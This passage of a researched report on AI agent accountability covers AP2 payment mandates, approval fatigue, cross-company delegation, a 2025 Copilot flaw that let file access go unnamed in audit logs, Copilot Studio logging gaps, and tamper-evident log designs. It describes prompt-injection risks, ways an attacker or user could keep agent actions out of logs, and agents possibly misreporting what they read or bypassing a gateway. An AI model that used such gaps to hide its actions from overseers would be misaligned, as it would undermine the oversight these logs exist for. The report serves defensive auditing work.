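AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. A bank can check the price limit but not "close to the main stage," so the agent has to turn that phrase into a list of acceptable tickets. If the agent lists seats in row 40 and the user signs without noticing, every later check will succeed, and the mandate will prove that the user permitted row 40. The user's own words may survive only in the transcript, because no required field in the mandate holds them.

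An attacker can cause the same kind of error on purpose. A mandate protects the terms after someone signs it, but it does not protect the product descriptions, messages and tool results that led to those terms. Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats to AP2 and rate eight as high in at least one type of deployment. They demonstrate all eight on their own test system and conclude that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted.

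AP2's designers concede much of this. They assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains instructions that hijack it, and they treat every language model in the system as a potential attacker. They address misread requests in three ways. The agent must repeat back what it expects to buy before the user approves. A shop that is unsure what the user wants can require the user to return and confirm. The limits in the mandate cap the loss whatever the model does.

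The last reply is the most persuasive because it does not depend on anyone reading carefully. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) describes a similar product demonstration, in which an agent allowed to make refunds under $25 made one for $18, and the software blocked another for $40 regardless of what the model had concluded. But a cap on losses does not make the purchase right, and it gives little protection to a user who sets a high limit to avoid interruptions.

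The cap also fails if nobody tracks how often a mandate is used, since an agent could use a $200 mandate twice and spend $400. Under AP2, the shopping agent's software should not present a mandate again unless it receives a signed rejection. Payment companies can refuse overlapping mandates but don't have to. This is a weak point in a protocol that treats the agent as a possible attacker, although AP2 requires the software to keep the receipts safe from the model. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a stricter check that would reserve the amount against both the single-purchase limit and the running total before issuing a single-use credential.

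A signature can prove that the account manager approved a $50,000 purchase without proving that the supplier lets account managers spend that much. The same proposal addresses this gap, which matters more to companies than to shoppers. *Provable Authority* would check the agent against the company's record of who may approve what, which already governs its human staff.

### What an approval is worth as evidence

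A recorded approval proves only that the user, or someone with access to their device, pressed a button. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who face constant requests approve them without proper review. Careful reviewers can miss errors too. In one of their examples, a user lets an agent work on a project's files but not on its financial folders, and a language model translates this into a rule that blocks a folder called "financials2023". A reviewer could easily approve that rule without remembering that another folder, called "budget", also holds financial data. Checking the rules against the user's instructions becomes harder as the list of rules grows.

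Besides the text that the person approved, an operator can record how long it was on the screen and how many other requests the person handled. Suppose the supplier's finance manager approved 200 emails in an hour:

$$\frac{3{,}600 \text{ seconds}}{200 \text{ approvals}} = 18 \text{ seconds per approval}$$

For emails of several paragraphs containing customer data, that pace suggests little scrutiny. A slower pace would be only weak evidence of understanding, because the manager might have been on the phone.

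Defenders of approvals can answer that approvals are meant to give someone a real chance to stop the action, and to establish who had that chance. US law gives this some support. South and colleagues point to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted. Under certain conditions, the Act offers relief to a person who makes a mistake when dealing with an automated system that gives them no reasonable way to correct it. A confirmation screen that lets the user fix an order would therefore probably weaken a later claim of mistake, even if the user barely looked at the screen.

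Another answer is to ask for approval less often. South and colleagues recommend fixed rules for routine actions and human approval for rare or sensitive ones. Auth0 describes a version in which the agent requests permission for one action, such as exporting a customer list, and the user gets a notification on their phone. The agent receives the token it needs only if the user approves, and the log records whether the user approved, refused or did not respond in time. This is stronger than an approval button inside the agent's own software because the agent cannot export the list without the user's approval, provided it holds no other token that permits the export.

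Enterprise-managed authorisation, by contrast, removes the employee's decision altogether. That makes sense for access to the company mail server, where the employee's consent added little, but it does not replace a decision about a particular email.

How much of this is worth doing depends on the stakes. Neely argues that mandates for an agent that drafts summaries would be "governance theatre", and that they become necessary when an agent spends money, commits the business or advises a customer. A company without a mandate may still be liable for what its agent does, and will find it harder to show that the agent exceeded its instructions. Under the legal doctrine of apparent authority, a business can be bound by acts that an outsider reasonably believed it had authorised. Air Canada lost when it argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. In November 2026, an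 Australian parliamentary committee recommended that the law be able to hold people and companies accountable for tasks they give to agents.

### Chains that cross company boundaries

Records of delegation are most likely to be incomplete where one company's agent passes work to another's. For example, the supplier's agent might ask a courier's agent to arrange a delivery, and the courier's agent might book a van from a third firm. The van firm may see only the courier's name, because the courier's login system issued the last token and was not required to include the supplier. The current version of AP2 would not solve this, because it does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another.

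RFC 8693 can express the whole chain, but companies use it inconsistently. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, attributes this to the lack of agreed rules for how different kinds of token should represent an agent, so companies have to use their own conventions. McGuinness proposes a common format with separate fields for the application, the person who gave permission and the agent using that permission. The proposal is an individual author's draft, and companies would still have to adopt it and agree to trust each other's tokens.

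South and colleagues suggest adding a receipt at each handover. In their example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies with what it understands it may do, such as read two columns of the 2025 transactions, and the user or the first agent approves this before the work begins. The log would then show where a misunderstanding arose, which a list of names cannot do. But the second company still has to enforce the limits, and the first can't easily check that it did. Longer chains also reveal more about customers and suppliers to every company involved. South and colleagues are similarly concerned that a central identity provider could track which services a person's agents use.

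An investigator can still use an incomplete delegation chain by asking each company for the next link, as securities regulators did with blue sheets, but a customer with a complaint lacks a regulator's legal powers.

All these schemes depend on the receiving service refusing requests without valid proof of permission. AP2 requires shops to verify this proof before completing a sale, and shops have good reason to comply because they may lose the money in a dispute. GitHub, where MJ Rathbun was active, and most mail servers have no such requirement.

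## File access missing from Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log

Until August 2025, Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft 365, could use a file's contents to answer a user without the audit log entry naming the file, even when the customer had auditing switched on. Audit trails often have gaps because different organisations hold different parts of the evidence, but that does not explain this gap, since Microsoft runs the office software, the file storage, Copilot and the audit log.

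### What the log is meant to record

Copilot answers questions and drafts documents using files, emails and chats that its user is allowed to open. According to Microsoft's documentation, any organisation that has enabled auditing gets a log entry for each interaction automatically, with no further setup. The entry has the record type "CopilotInteraction" and gives the user, the time and the application. A field called "AccessedResources" should list everything Copilot accessed in response to the request, along with each item's sensitivity label and whether Copilot read, created or modified it. If the supplier's account manager asked Copilot about a rival client's contract, a simplified entry might look like this:

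```
type:      CopilotInteraction
user:      account manager
time:      10:02:11
app:       Copilot Chat
messages:  prompt 481, response 482
accessed:  read, rival-contract.docx, Confidential
```

In an online Q&A hosted by Gilbert (2024), a Microsoft employee explained that the log attributes the access to the user because Copilot acts on the user's behalf. The record type still shows that the access went through Copilot. When people open a document themselves, SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage service, creates a "FileAccessed" entry instead.

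The entry identifies the prompt and the response only by number. Their text is in the user's mailbox, where investigators can search for it with Microsoft's eDiscovery tools, which are designed for legal cases. According to Microsoft, the audit log also does not capture the user's device or any meeting transcripts that Copilot consults in Teams.

By default, Microsoft keeps Copilot's audit entries for 180 days. It keeps SharePoint's file entries for a year if the user has a top-tier licence, and customers can pay to keep either kind for up to ten years. A longer retention period applies only to entries created after the customer sets it.

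In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) published a playbook for investigating Copilot activity. According to TechInformed, Microsoft tells investigators to determine an incident's "blast radius", or how much damage it did, from the resources named in the log entries. If an entry omits a file, the investigator will underestimate the damage. The same log now also covers Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which can carry out tasks in a browser and run prompts on a schedule.

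### The missing file names

Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, came across the flaw on 4 July 2025. According to his account in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he was testing a new product feature that relied on the audit log when he noticed that the log was unreliable. He then found that a user could deliberately keep file access out of the log with a simple request about the form of Copilot's answer. An employee about to join a competitor could have used Copilot to read company documents without the log showing which ones. Because Korman had first seen the problem by chance, he thought that any organisation using Copilot probably had incomplete logs.

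Korman described the log as empty. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) explains more precisely that the log had an entry for the interaction, but without the file's name. In the supplier's case, an investigator would see that the account manager had used Copilot at 10:02, but the last line, where the file's name should be, would be blank.

According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, had already described the problem publicly at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. Korman reported it to Microsoft as soon as he had confirmed it. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's tracking page still showed that staff were trying to reproduce the problem. On 2 August Microsoft told him a full fix would follow on 17 August and he could publish the day after the fix. On 14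 August it told him it had no plans to inform customers.

After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros tried a similar request, and the audit entry listed the files that Copilot had reviewed. This independent test covered only one request, so it doesn't show that Copilot now records every file it reads.

### Which component should write the entry

Korman regretted that Microsoft had not published the details, so any account of the cause is an inference. The omission depended on how Copilot presented its answer. The software therefore probably compiled the log's list of files at least partly from the references attached to the answer, when it should have used a record of the files it had fetched.

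Another possibility is that Copilot took text from the "semantic index" without opening the file, and that the logging code missed this. Microsoft builds this index from the text of SharePoint files and uses it for Copilot's searches. But that alone would not explain why the form of the answer affected whether the access was logged.

Under either explanation, the safest design is for the component that fetches the text to write the entry. It would work as follows:

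1. Copilot asks a retrieval service for text from a file or from the index.
2. The service checks that the user may read the file.
3. The service records the user, the file and its version.
4. Once the log has confirmed the entry, the service gives the text to the model.

Nothing the model writes afterwards can then affect the entry. Shah and Kathrotia recommended that the surrounding software write the log because a model may misreport what it read. If the inference about Copilot is right, ordinary software did write Copilot's entries, but it took some of their contents from the model's answer, so the log was no more reliable than the answer. The recommendation would then need the added condition that the software record file access without relying on the model's answer.

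The drawbacks of this design are that Copilot could not read files while the log was down, and that the list would include files Copilot fetched but did not use. Office 365 for IT Pros cites the law firm Redgrave's concern that the other side in a lawsuit could demand every file Copilot had consulted, however briefly. Labeling fetched files separately from cited ones would help a company argue that some of them were irrelevant. A shorter list would make that argument unnecessary, but it would omit some files that Copilot did access.

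### Finding out that entries are missing

Tamper detection would not have exposed this flaw, because it can reveal changes to an entry but not details that were never recorded. To find such omissions, an organisation has to compare the log with information from another source.

An organisation can check the log most reliably by comparing it with actions it has carried out itself. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes such a test on Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. The researchers created an agent, changed its sign-in and conversation-logging settings, published it and shared it with other users. They waited 24 hours for the entries to arrive, then compared the log with Microsoft's list of the events it should contain and found that four types of event were missing.

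An attacker with permission to edit an agent could have used these gaps to remove the sign-in requirement, turn off conversation logging and extract data anonymously. The log would not have recorded the changes, and it would not have recorded the conversations either, because Microsoft creates a CopilotInteraction entry only when the user has signed in.

Microsoft had fixed the logging of all four events by October 2025, but in November Datadog found that two were missing again. One of them later appeared in only some tests, and in March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the fault. An organisation therefore needs to repeat its tests even after a fix. It should also check its list of expected events, because the documentation can be wrong. When Datadog reported a fifth missing event, Microsoft said the behaviour was intended and corrected its documentation.

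The supplier could test Copilot by storing a file that contains an invented fact, such as a project code, and asking a question that only this file can answer. If Copilot answers correctly, it must have obtained the file's contents, and the file should appear in the log. The tester should read the whole log entry before reporting a gap. In one sample in Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview*, the AccessedResources list is empty, but the Word document the user was working in appears in a different field, "Contexts".

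If the supplier runs 59 such tests and the log includes the file every time, the failure rate could still be up to about 5%, and the result would apply only to requests similar to those tested. Aegis's perfect score against 48 attacks has the same limits. The flaw Korman found occurs with one form of request, so the supplier could ask a different question 59 times without a failure and miss it. Varying the requests, applications and file types is more useful than repeating one test many times.

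Tests cannot show what happened in real conversations, so an organisation may also want to compare the audit log with other records. SharePoint's own log is a poor choice for this. A read through Copilot is supposed to create a CopilotInteraction entry, not a FileAccessed one, so SharePoint's log may contain nothing to compare.

The log also contains entries that no person caused. In *Get Data on how users are accessing/Modifying files stored in SharePoint*, a Microsoft forum moderator told Monteiro (2026) that FileAccessed entries include automated reads by search and by Copilot's indexing. In another thread, *What level of M365/EntraID/Azure auditing is needed to unequivocally determine user activity*, an administrator traced such entries to a browser that had preloaded files the user never opened.

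The conversations in the user's mailbox are a better source than the audit log because they include Copilot's answers. If an answer quotes the rival's contract and the audit entry names no file, the supplier has found a gap in the log. Office 365 for IT Pros examined the mailbox records after the fix and found that they also listed the files Copilot had consulted. Customers can now retrieve interactions through Microsoft's aiInteractionHistory interface, although Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders* (2026) notes that it is hard to work out what the records contain. Both the mailbox and the audit log depend on Copilot's software to report what it did, so one fault could affect both.

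### What the fix left unresolved

The fix did not restore the missing names. Entries from before August 2025 are still good evidence that Copilot accessed the files they name, but a file's absence from those entries is weaker evidence that Copilot did not access it.

How much weaker depends on the user. Suppose an investigator initially sees a probability $p$ that an employee read a certain file through Copilot, and that the flaw hid a share $m$ of such reads. If no entry names the file, and the log never names a file that Copilot did not access, the probability becomes

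$$P(\text{read} \mid \text{no entry names the file}) = \frac{pm}{pm + (1 - p)}$$

If $p$ is 20% and the flaw hid a tenth of reads, the result is about 2.4%, so the log would still be strong evidence of the employee's innocence. But if the employee knew how to cause the omission and always did so, $m$ is 1 and the probability stays at 20%, so the log is no evidence of innocence.

Microsoft defended its silence by explaining when it issues a CVE, the public identifier that customers use to find out which security flaws they need to fix. It first told Korman that it issues CVEs when customers have to act to stay protected, whereas this fix would reach them automatically. That resembles the practice Microsoft (2022) had described for cloud services, based on a rule from 2019. But in *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft had promised CVEs for critical cloud flaws even when customers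 don't have to act. When Korman pointed this out, Microsoft replied that it had rated the flaw "important", which is below "critical".

Korman concedes that this answer is consistent with Microsoft's policy but disagrees with the policy. Under the CVE programme's rules, which Microsoft quoted in its 2024 announcement, a company should also issue an identifier if a flaw requires "risk assessment" by others, and he argues that this one did. Companies subject to HIPAA, the US health privacy law, may rely on the log to show who saw patients' data, and they had to decide whether they could still do so.

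Microsoft's position is reasonable for future protection. Customers had nothing to install and, according to the 2024 announcement, some do not want to spend time on flaws of this kind. Korman has the stronger argument about past logs, because customers could have exported the old entries, picked out the Copilot interactions with no file named, and compared them with the conversations in users' mailboxes.

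They also had limited time before the log entries expired. When Korman published his account on 19 August 2025, entries from before about 20 February had already expired under the default retention period, including those from the first six months after Bargury's talk. The last entries from before the fix expired in mid-February 2026. A customer who learned of the flaw before then could not have kept the remaining entries by lengthening the retention period, because the change would not have applied to existing entries.

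*Security risks for customers using other AI tools*, a 2026 Microsoft paper that promotes Copilot, recommends that other companies' tools log which files they accessed and which users initiated the access. Microsoft also issued a CVE in 2026 for a Copilot flaw that could disclose information, although customers did not need to take any action. The AI Incident Database has an entry on the 2025 flaw, based on Korman's account.

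Microsoft could have warned customers without issuing a CVE. In February 2024, it notified administrators in *MC720180* (2024) that AccessedResources would soon include links to meeting recordings. A similar notice in August 2025 could have given the dates of the gap and explained how to find the doubtful entries before they expired.

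## Logs that reveal tampering

Copilot's faulty audit entries were incomplete from the start. Someone can also falsify a complete entry later, and the people best placed to do so often work for the organisation with the most to lose. Suppose the client sues the supplier over the discount email. The evidence is in the supplier's gateway database, where one of the supplier's own administrators could change "blocked" to "approved" in a few seconds without the client being able to tell. Even if nobody had altered the entry, the supplier would be unable to prove it.

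Software cannot reliably stop the owner of a computer from changing the files on it. Engineers therefore aim for a tamper-evident log, which lets other people detect later changes.

### Hashes, signatures and chains

A hash, the short fingerprint that AP2 uses to tie a payment to an order, has a fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes whether the input is one word or a million emails. Finding two inputs with the same hash should be impractical.

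A digital signature ties data to its signer, who keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key to calculate a signature from the data's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the data. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the data, but that person can still sign a different version later.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash:

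$$h_i = H(\text{entry}_i \parallel h_{i-1})$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\parallel$ means that the software joins the two pieces of data. Suppose the supplier's agent sent its second draft without approval. The log might look like this, with invented hashes of four characters:

```
entry   content                      previous   hash
1       call 017 blocked             none       3f9a
2       call 018 held for approval   3f9a       b27c
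3       call 018 sent                b27c       81d4
```

An administrator who wants to hide the missing approval changes entry 2 to "call 018 approved". An auditor recalculates that entry's hash and gets e05b, which does not match the stored b27c. The administrator could replace b27c with e05b, but entry 3 would still give b27c as the previous hash. If the administrator corrects that too, the hash of entry 3 changes from 81d4 to, say, 5c16. Anyone who had written down 81d4 would know that someone had altered the log.

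### What a chain leaves open

If nobody outside the supplier has a copy of the hash 81d4, the administrator's tampering will go undetected. Calculating a hash requires no secret, so anyone who can write to the log can rebuild the rest of the chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) measured about 48 microseconds to record each entry in a chain. At that speed, rebuilding 10,000 entries would take about half a second. Signing the entries would stop an intruder who lacks the key, but not an administrator who controls the gateway that holds it.

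Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. If the administrator deletes entry 3, the first two still form a valid chain and nothing in them shows that the email went out. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) says that auditors can replay a chain to confirm that nobody has truncated it. That works only if the auditors already know the latest hash or the number of entries.

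The remedy is to give the latest hash to someone the log's owner does not control. The supplier could email it to the client every evening. If the supplier later rewrote or shortened the part of the log that the hash covers, the log would no longer match the client's copy of the hash. Entries made since the last email could still be changed without detection, so sending the hash more often leaves fewer entries at risk. Outside copies can also reveal a fork, in which the owner keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people. Each version is a valid chain, so people can detect the fork only by comparing the hashes they received.

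Nian and colleagues grade log integrity on four levels. Only two of the earlier approaches they surveyed protected records against silent changes at all.

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed |
| 1 | Append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries | The storage has to work as intended |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Someone can rebuild the chain or cut off its end |
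| 3 | Signed | Whoever holds the key can sign a rewritten log |

The scale doesn't cover who holds the log and the key. In a dispute with the supplier, an append-only store run by an outside auditor would be better evidence than a log signed with a key the supplier holds. The level also doesn't show which fields a signature covers. Aegis gets the top level, although the sample code in its paper leaves the gateway's decision out of the signed part. Signing an old log doesn't show that its earlier contents are intact either, because, as Nian and colleagues point out, someone may have changed it before it was signed.

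Cryptography can solve part of the problem of keys. In 1997, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined "forward integrity", which means that an intruder who takes over a computer cannot secretly change the entries it recorded before the break-in. One way to achieve this is to keep replacing the key. The computer starts with a secret key that a trusted machine elsewhere also holds, and uses it to calculate a check code for each entry. At regular intervals, it derives a new key from the current one, using a calculation that is infeasible to reverse, and erases the old key. An intruder finds only the current key and cannot use it to forge codes made with earlier keys. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that also prevents the intruder from reading the earlier entries.

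Forward integrity protects an honest operator from a later intruder, but it would not protect the client from the supplier, whose administrators could have kept a copy of the first key.

### Proving that one entry is among a million

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach assume that the log's owner may be dishonest from the start. Whenever someone submits an entry, the owner must return a signed summary of the whole log. The submitter immediately passes the summary to auditors, so the submitter cannot later help the owner remove the entry. The auditors, at least one of whom must be honest, can demand proof that a given entry is in the log and that the log still contains everything an earlier summary covered.

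A hash chain makes such proofs large. To connect an old entry to the latest hash, the owner has to supply at least one hash for every entry in between. In a log of a million entries, the proof for an entry in the middle would need 500,000 hashes, or 16 megabytes.

A Merkle tree needs far fewer because it combines hashes in pairs. With four entries, it looks like this:

```
             root
           /      \
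         P          Q
       /   \      /   \
      A     B    C     D
      |     |    |     |
      1     2    3     4
```

A to D are the hashes of the four entries. P is the hash of A and B together, Q is the hash of C and D, and the root is the hash of P and Q. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the owner supplies the entry, D and P. The auditor hashes the entry to get C, hashes C and D together to get Q, then hashes P and Q together. If the result matches the root the owner published earlier, entry 3 was in the log at that time and nobody has changed it since.

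Each extra layer doubles the number of entries but adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty layers are enough for 1,048,576 entries, so the hashes in a proof for a log of a million entries take up

$$20 \times 32 \text{ bytes} = 640 \text{ bytes}$$

Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced a 3-kilobyte proof for a log of 80 million events, where a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes. The prototype handled 1,750 events per second on a single processor core.

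Short proofs also help with confidentiality. The client could check the entry for its own email without seeing what the supplier wrote to anyone else. But it would receive the hash of a neighbouring entry and could test guesses against that hash. If the entry were short and predictable, such as "refund of $20 approved", the client might work out its contents. To prevent this, the supplier should add random data to each entry before hashing it.

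The other proof, that the log has only grown, can be just as short. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives an example in which a log grows from four entries to seven. The owner supplies one hash covering the three new entries, and the auditor combines it with the old root to get the new one. An owner who had altered any of the first four entries could not feasibly find a hash that produced the new root from the old one.

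Crosby and Wallach's version of the tree also lets the owner delete old entries under agreed rules and prove that no others are missing. That would suit a supplier that must erase customers' data after a fixed period.

### Certificate Transparency and its watchers

These proofs are useful only if somebody asks for them. As Crosby and Wallach write, "Tamper-evidence requires auditing." Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, shows how well auditing works in practice.

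A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real version of a website. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and a single careless or compromised authority can endanger everyone who trusts it. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of unauthorised certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), this attack motivated a system of public certificate logs. Several independent organisations now run these logs, and many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with signed promises from at least two of the organisations to log it. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they did not request.

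The logs are Merkle trees, so anyone holding a signed promise can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. Failure to supply that proof is evidence against the log. The design doesn't fully solve the problem of forks, where a dishonest log could show different versions to different people. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

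Having a public log did not ensure that the right people read it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to Cloudflare, without permission. Fina submitted them to the public logs, but Cloudflare noticed only in September 2025, after outsiders raised the alarm. Cloudflare runs some of these logs and offers its customers alerts about suspicious certificates. Its own alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, and it had not switched them on for all its domains because there were too many routine alerts to review. It also misjudged the first two reports of the problem. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* describes a later filter that removes alerts about certificates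 Cloudflare manages itself, so that unexpected ones stand out.

Anyone who publishes hashes of agents' logs is likely to have similar trouble. A public record is useful only if someone has the time and the duty to read it, as was true of the 97 warning emails at Knight Capital.

The browsers' refusal to accept unlogged certificates may be the more valuable part of the system, because it gives authorities a strong reason to log every certificate they issue. Cloudflare called its discovery of Fina's certificates lucky because most software that uses 1.1.1.1 doesn't require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have kept them out of the logs. The equivalent for agents would be a mail server that rejected an agent's email unless the email came with proof that it had been logged.

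### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues combine these techniques in a recorder for agents. Their prototype, about 1,500 lines of Python, intercepts each tool call and records the action the model proposed, the command that ran, and the command's effects. It also records the rules applied, any human approval, the sources the agent had used, the versions of its code, and who delegated the task. If the supplier's billing agent asked a courier's agent to arrange a delivery, the courier's record would include the hash of the billing agent's entry, so an investigator could match the two companies' logs.

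The recorder omits the model's written reasoning by design. The paper argues that reasoning varies between models, raises privacy concerns, and may be covered by provider contracts that forbid customers to log it. An auditor loses some context, but the reasoning would be weak evidence of why the agent acted.

The recorder protects its entries in four steps:

1. It links each entry to the previous one in a hash chain.
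2. After a set number of entries, such as 100, it builds a Merkle tree from them.
3. It combines the root of this tree, $M_t$, with the result for the previous batch, $R_{t-1}$, to get $R_t = H(M_t \parallel R_{t-1})$. A missing batch would break this second chain.
4. It publishes $R_t$ on a blockchain, a public database that many independent computers maintain, so that no single party can easily rewrite it.

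The content of the entries never goes on the blockchain. The operator can encrypt each entry with a separate key, and could then decrypt three entries for an auditor while keeping the other 997 encrypted. This works only if the auditor cooperates. If a court ordered the operator to hand over the key for a whole batch, the recipient could read everything in it.

The threat model is an intruder who takes over the agent's computer and then tries to change, delete or reorder entries, or to fork the log. The scheme requires at least one of three conditions: the published hashes stay available, the outside checkers' keys and systems stay secure, or a copy of the log exists on another machine. Like Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, it gives no guarantee about entries written after the break-in.

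To test the design, they simulated a log of 10,000 entries and tried each attack in ten places. The table gives the number of attempts that each version of the recorder detected:

| Attack | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and published hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reorder entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
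| Fork the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain failed only at the last entry, which has no successor to expose the change, so the 90% comes from testing ten places, one of which was the end. The middle column also looks more reassuring than it should, because the simulated intruder apparently did not rebuild the later hashes. An intruder who rebuilt both the chain and the trees would have passed the check until someone compared the result with an outside copy. The authors note that detecting a cut-off end after a break-in requires a copy on another machine.

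The protections add little work. Recording an entry took a median of 47.6 microseconds with every protection, compared with 20.3 for a plain log, and the entry grew from 272 to 512 bytes. About one entry in 100 took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because it completed a batch and the recorder had to sign the result. The workloads were artificial except for five recorded runs of a coding agent, which together contained only 38 events.

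Publishing more often costs more but leaves fewer entries exposed. The authors estimated the cost of protecting 100,000 entries on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and on a cheaper network built on top of it:

| Entries per published hash | Longest exposure at one entry per second | Cheaper network | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
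| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

The cost estimates come from multiplying the computing work measured on a test network by assumed fees, so real prices will vary. Still, cost is hardly an obstacle on the cheaper network.

The researchers also planted failures in the simulated logs and tried to find them. Searching a plain log for the safety check on a destructive command returned 79 results, only one of them relevant. A query on the recorder's "policy" field returned only the relevant one. This helps investigators, but the benefit comes from well-organised fields, which an ordinary database could provide without cryptography.

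The paper recommends a blockchain for disputes between parties who never agreed on a neutral third party. According to the paper, a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits, and two companies that already trust the same auditor may find a shared log or a timestamping service cheaper and simpler. The paper includes no test of the blockchain against signed summaries or commercial timestamping services.

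Even those parties must know in advance which blockchain account belongs to the recorder. If the client did not know this, the supplier could publish two histories from two accounts and later point to the more convenient one. An operator could also delay publishing until it knew whether an entry was embarrassing, and only an outsider who was watching for gaps would notice. If the operator then lost or withheld the entries, the published hash would prove that a log had existed but not what was in it.

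### Approvals of the model and a proposed common format

Ojewale and colleagues use a hash chain to track the history of the model itself. Their software library can record training data, test results, deployments and human approvals in a single chained file. In one of their scenarios, a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank has to find out which version was running, what instructions it had and who approved its release. Such a file would complement a log of an agent's actions. If the supplier's gateway recorded only that "billing agent, version 14" sent the discount email, the file could show what version 14 consisted of and who had allowed it to contact clients.

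The library is a demonstration and has the weaknesses of a plain hash chain, although the paper suggests signatures and outside timestamps as stronger options. The paper does not test the library against tampering. It also cautions that a trail shows the order of events but not that one caused another.

With so many designs, companies may find it hard to read each other's logs. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format with required fields for the agent, its version, the action and the outcome. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is dated 19 August 2026 and expires in February 2027. It is not an adopted standard, and it carries the usual notice that people should cite it only as "work in progress".

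The draft's most useful idea is to record some decisions before the action takes place. An entry written afterwards can't prove that a check came first, so the draft requires software to log a refusal before the refusal can have any effect. It also requires separate entries for the authorisation and the result when an action changes outside systems in a high-risk use. However, the software itself labels each entry as written before or after the action, so a dishonest operator could write the authorisation an hour late and label it "pre_execution". An outside timestamp would expose this, but the draft only recommends one, and only for agents with stronger identity checks.

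Sharif also recommends that a gateway or another independent component write the log, arguing that such a component has no incentive to omit or alter entries. This is a good reason to keep the log out of the agent's control, but it is less convincing in a dispute with the supplier, which runs both the agent and the gateway.

For privacy, the draft bans raw inputs and outputs from the log and allows only their hashes. If the client provided a copy of the discount email, an auditor could check it against the hash, but could not learn from the log what the email said. The supplier would have to keep the text in a separate system.

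The draft's method for deleting personal data could also be abused. The operator replaces the entry with a "tombstone" that gives the reason for the deletion and retains the original entry's hash. The next entry no longer matches the content before it, so checking software uses the retained hash to accept the break. An administrator could remove an embarrassing entry and claim that a customer had requested the deletion. The tombstone would reveal the deletion, but an auditor would still need to see the customer's request to verify the reason.

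### What an intact log cannot prove

A hash protects whatever the recorder wrote, including a faulty mail tool's "accepted" or a Copilot entry with no file name.

An unbroken chain can still omit actions that never reached the recorder. An email that bypasses the gateway creates no entry, so it leaves no gap in the numbering. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. They suggest that future versions could run the gateway on hardware that proves to outsiders which program is running. The client could then check that the supplier had not switched the recorder off, although an agent might still find a route outside the protected hardware.

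A signed approval also does not prove that the manager had the authority to give it. For the discount email, the same entry might be the best evidence that the supplier broke its own rules.

### When write-once storage is enough

Since cryptography leaves these questions open, a company may reasonably doubt that it needs much of it. Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a record until a set date. The supplier could put such a store under its compliance team and let the engineers who run the agent add entries but not remove them. To alter the log, an engineer would then have to get around the storage's protections and persuade the compliance team to help. Sharif recommends a similar arrangement, with an hourly or daily comparison between the protected store and the working database.

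This has an advantage over hashing alone, because a hash can reveal that an entry is missing but cannot restore it. The weakness is that security depends on the storage working correctly, as Crosby and Wallach observed in a talk on their paper. Checking this with a hash chain takes little computation.

Separate administrators and write-once storage will often be enough when a company has questions about its own agents. They are less convincing to a client who is suing the company, because both teams of administrators answer to the same management. Sending the log's latest hash to the client or an outside auditor every evening would mostly solve that problem, at almost no cost and without a blockchain.

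The same habit could have helped MJ Rathbun's operator, who had no way to show that the released SOUL.md file was genuine. If the operator had kept every version and given someone else a hash of each one when it was made, Shambaugh could have checked which lines were in the file before the attack.

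## Anthropic's search of 481 million agent transcripts

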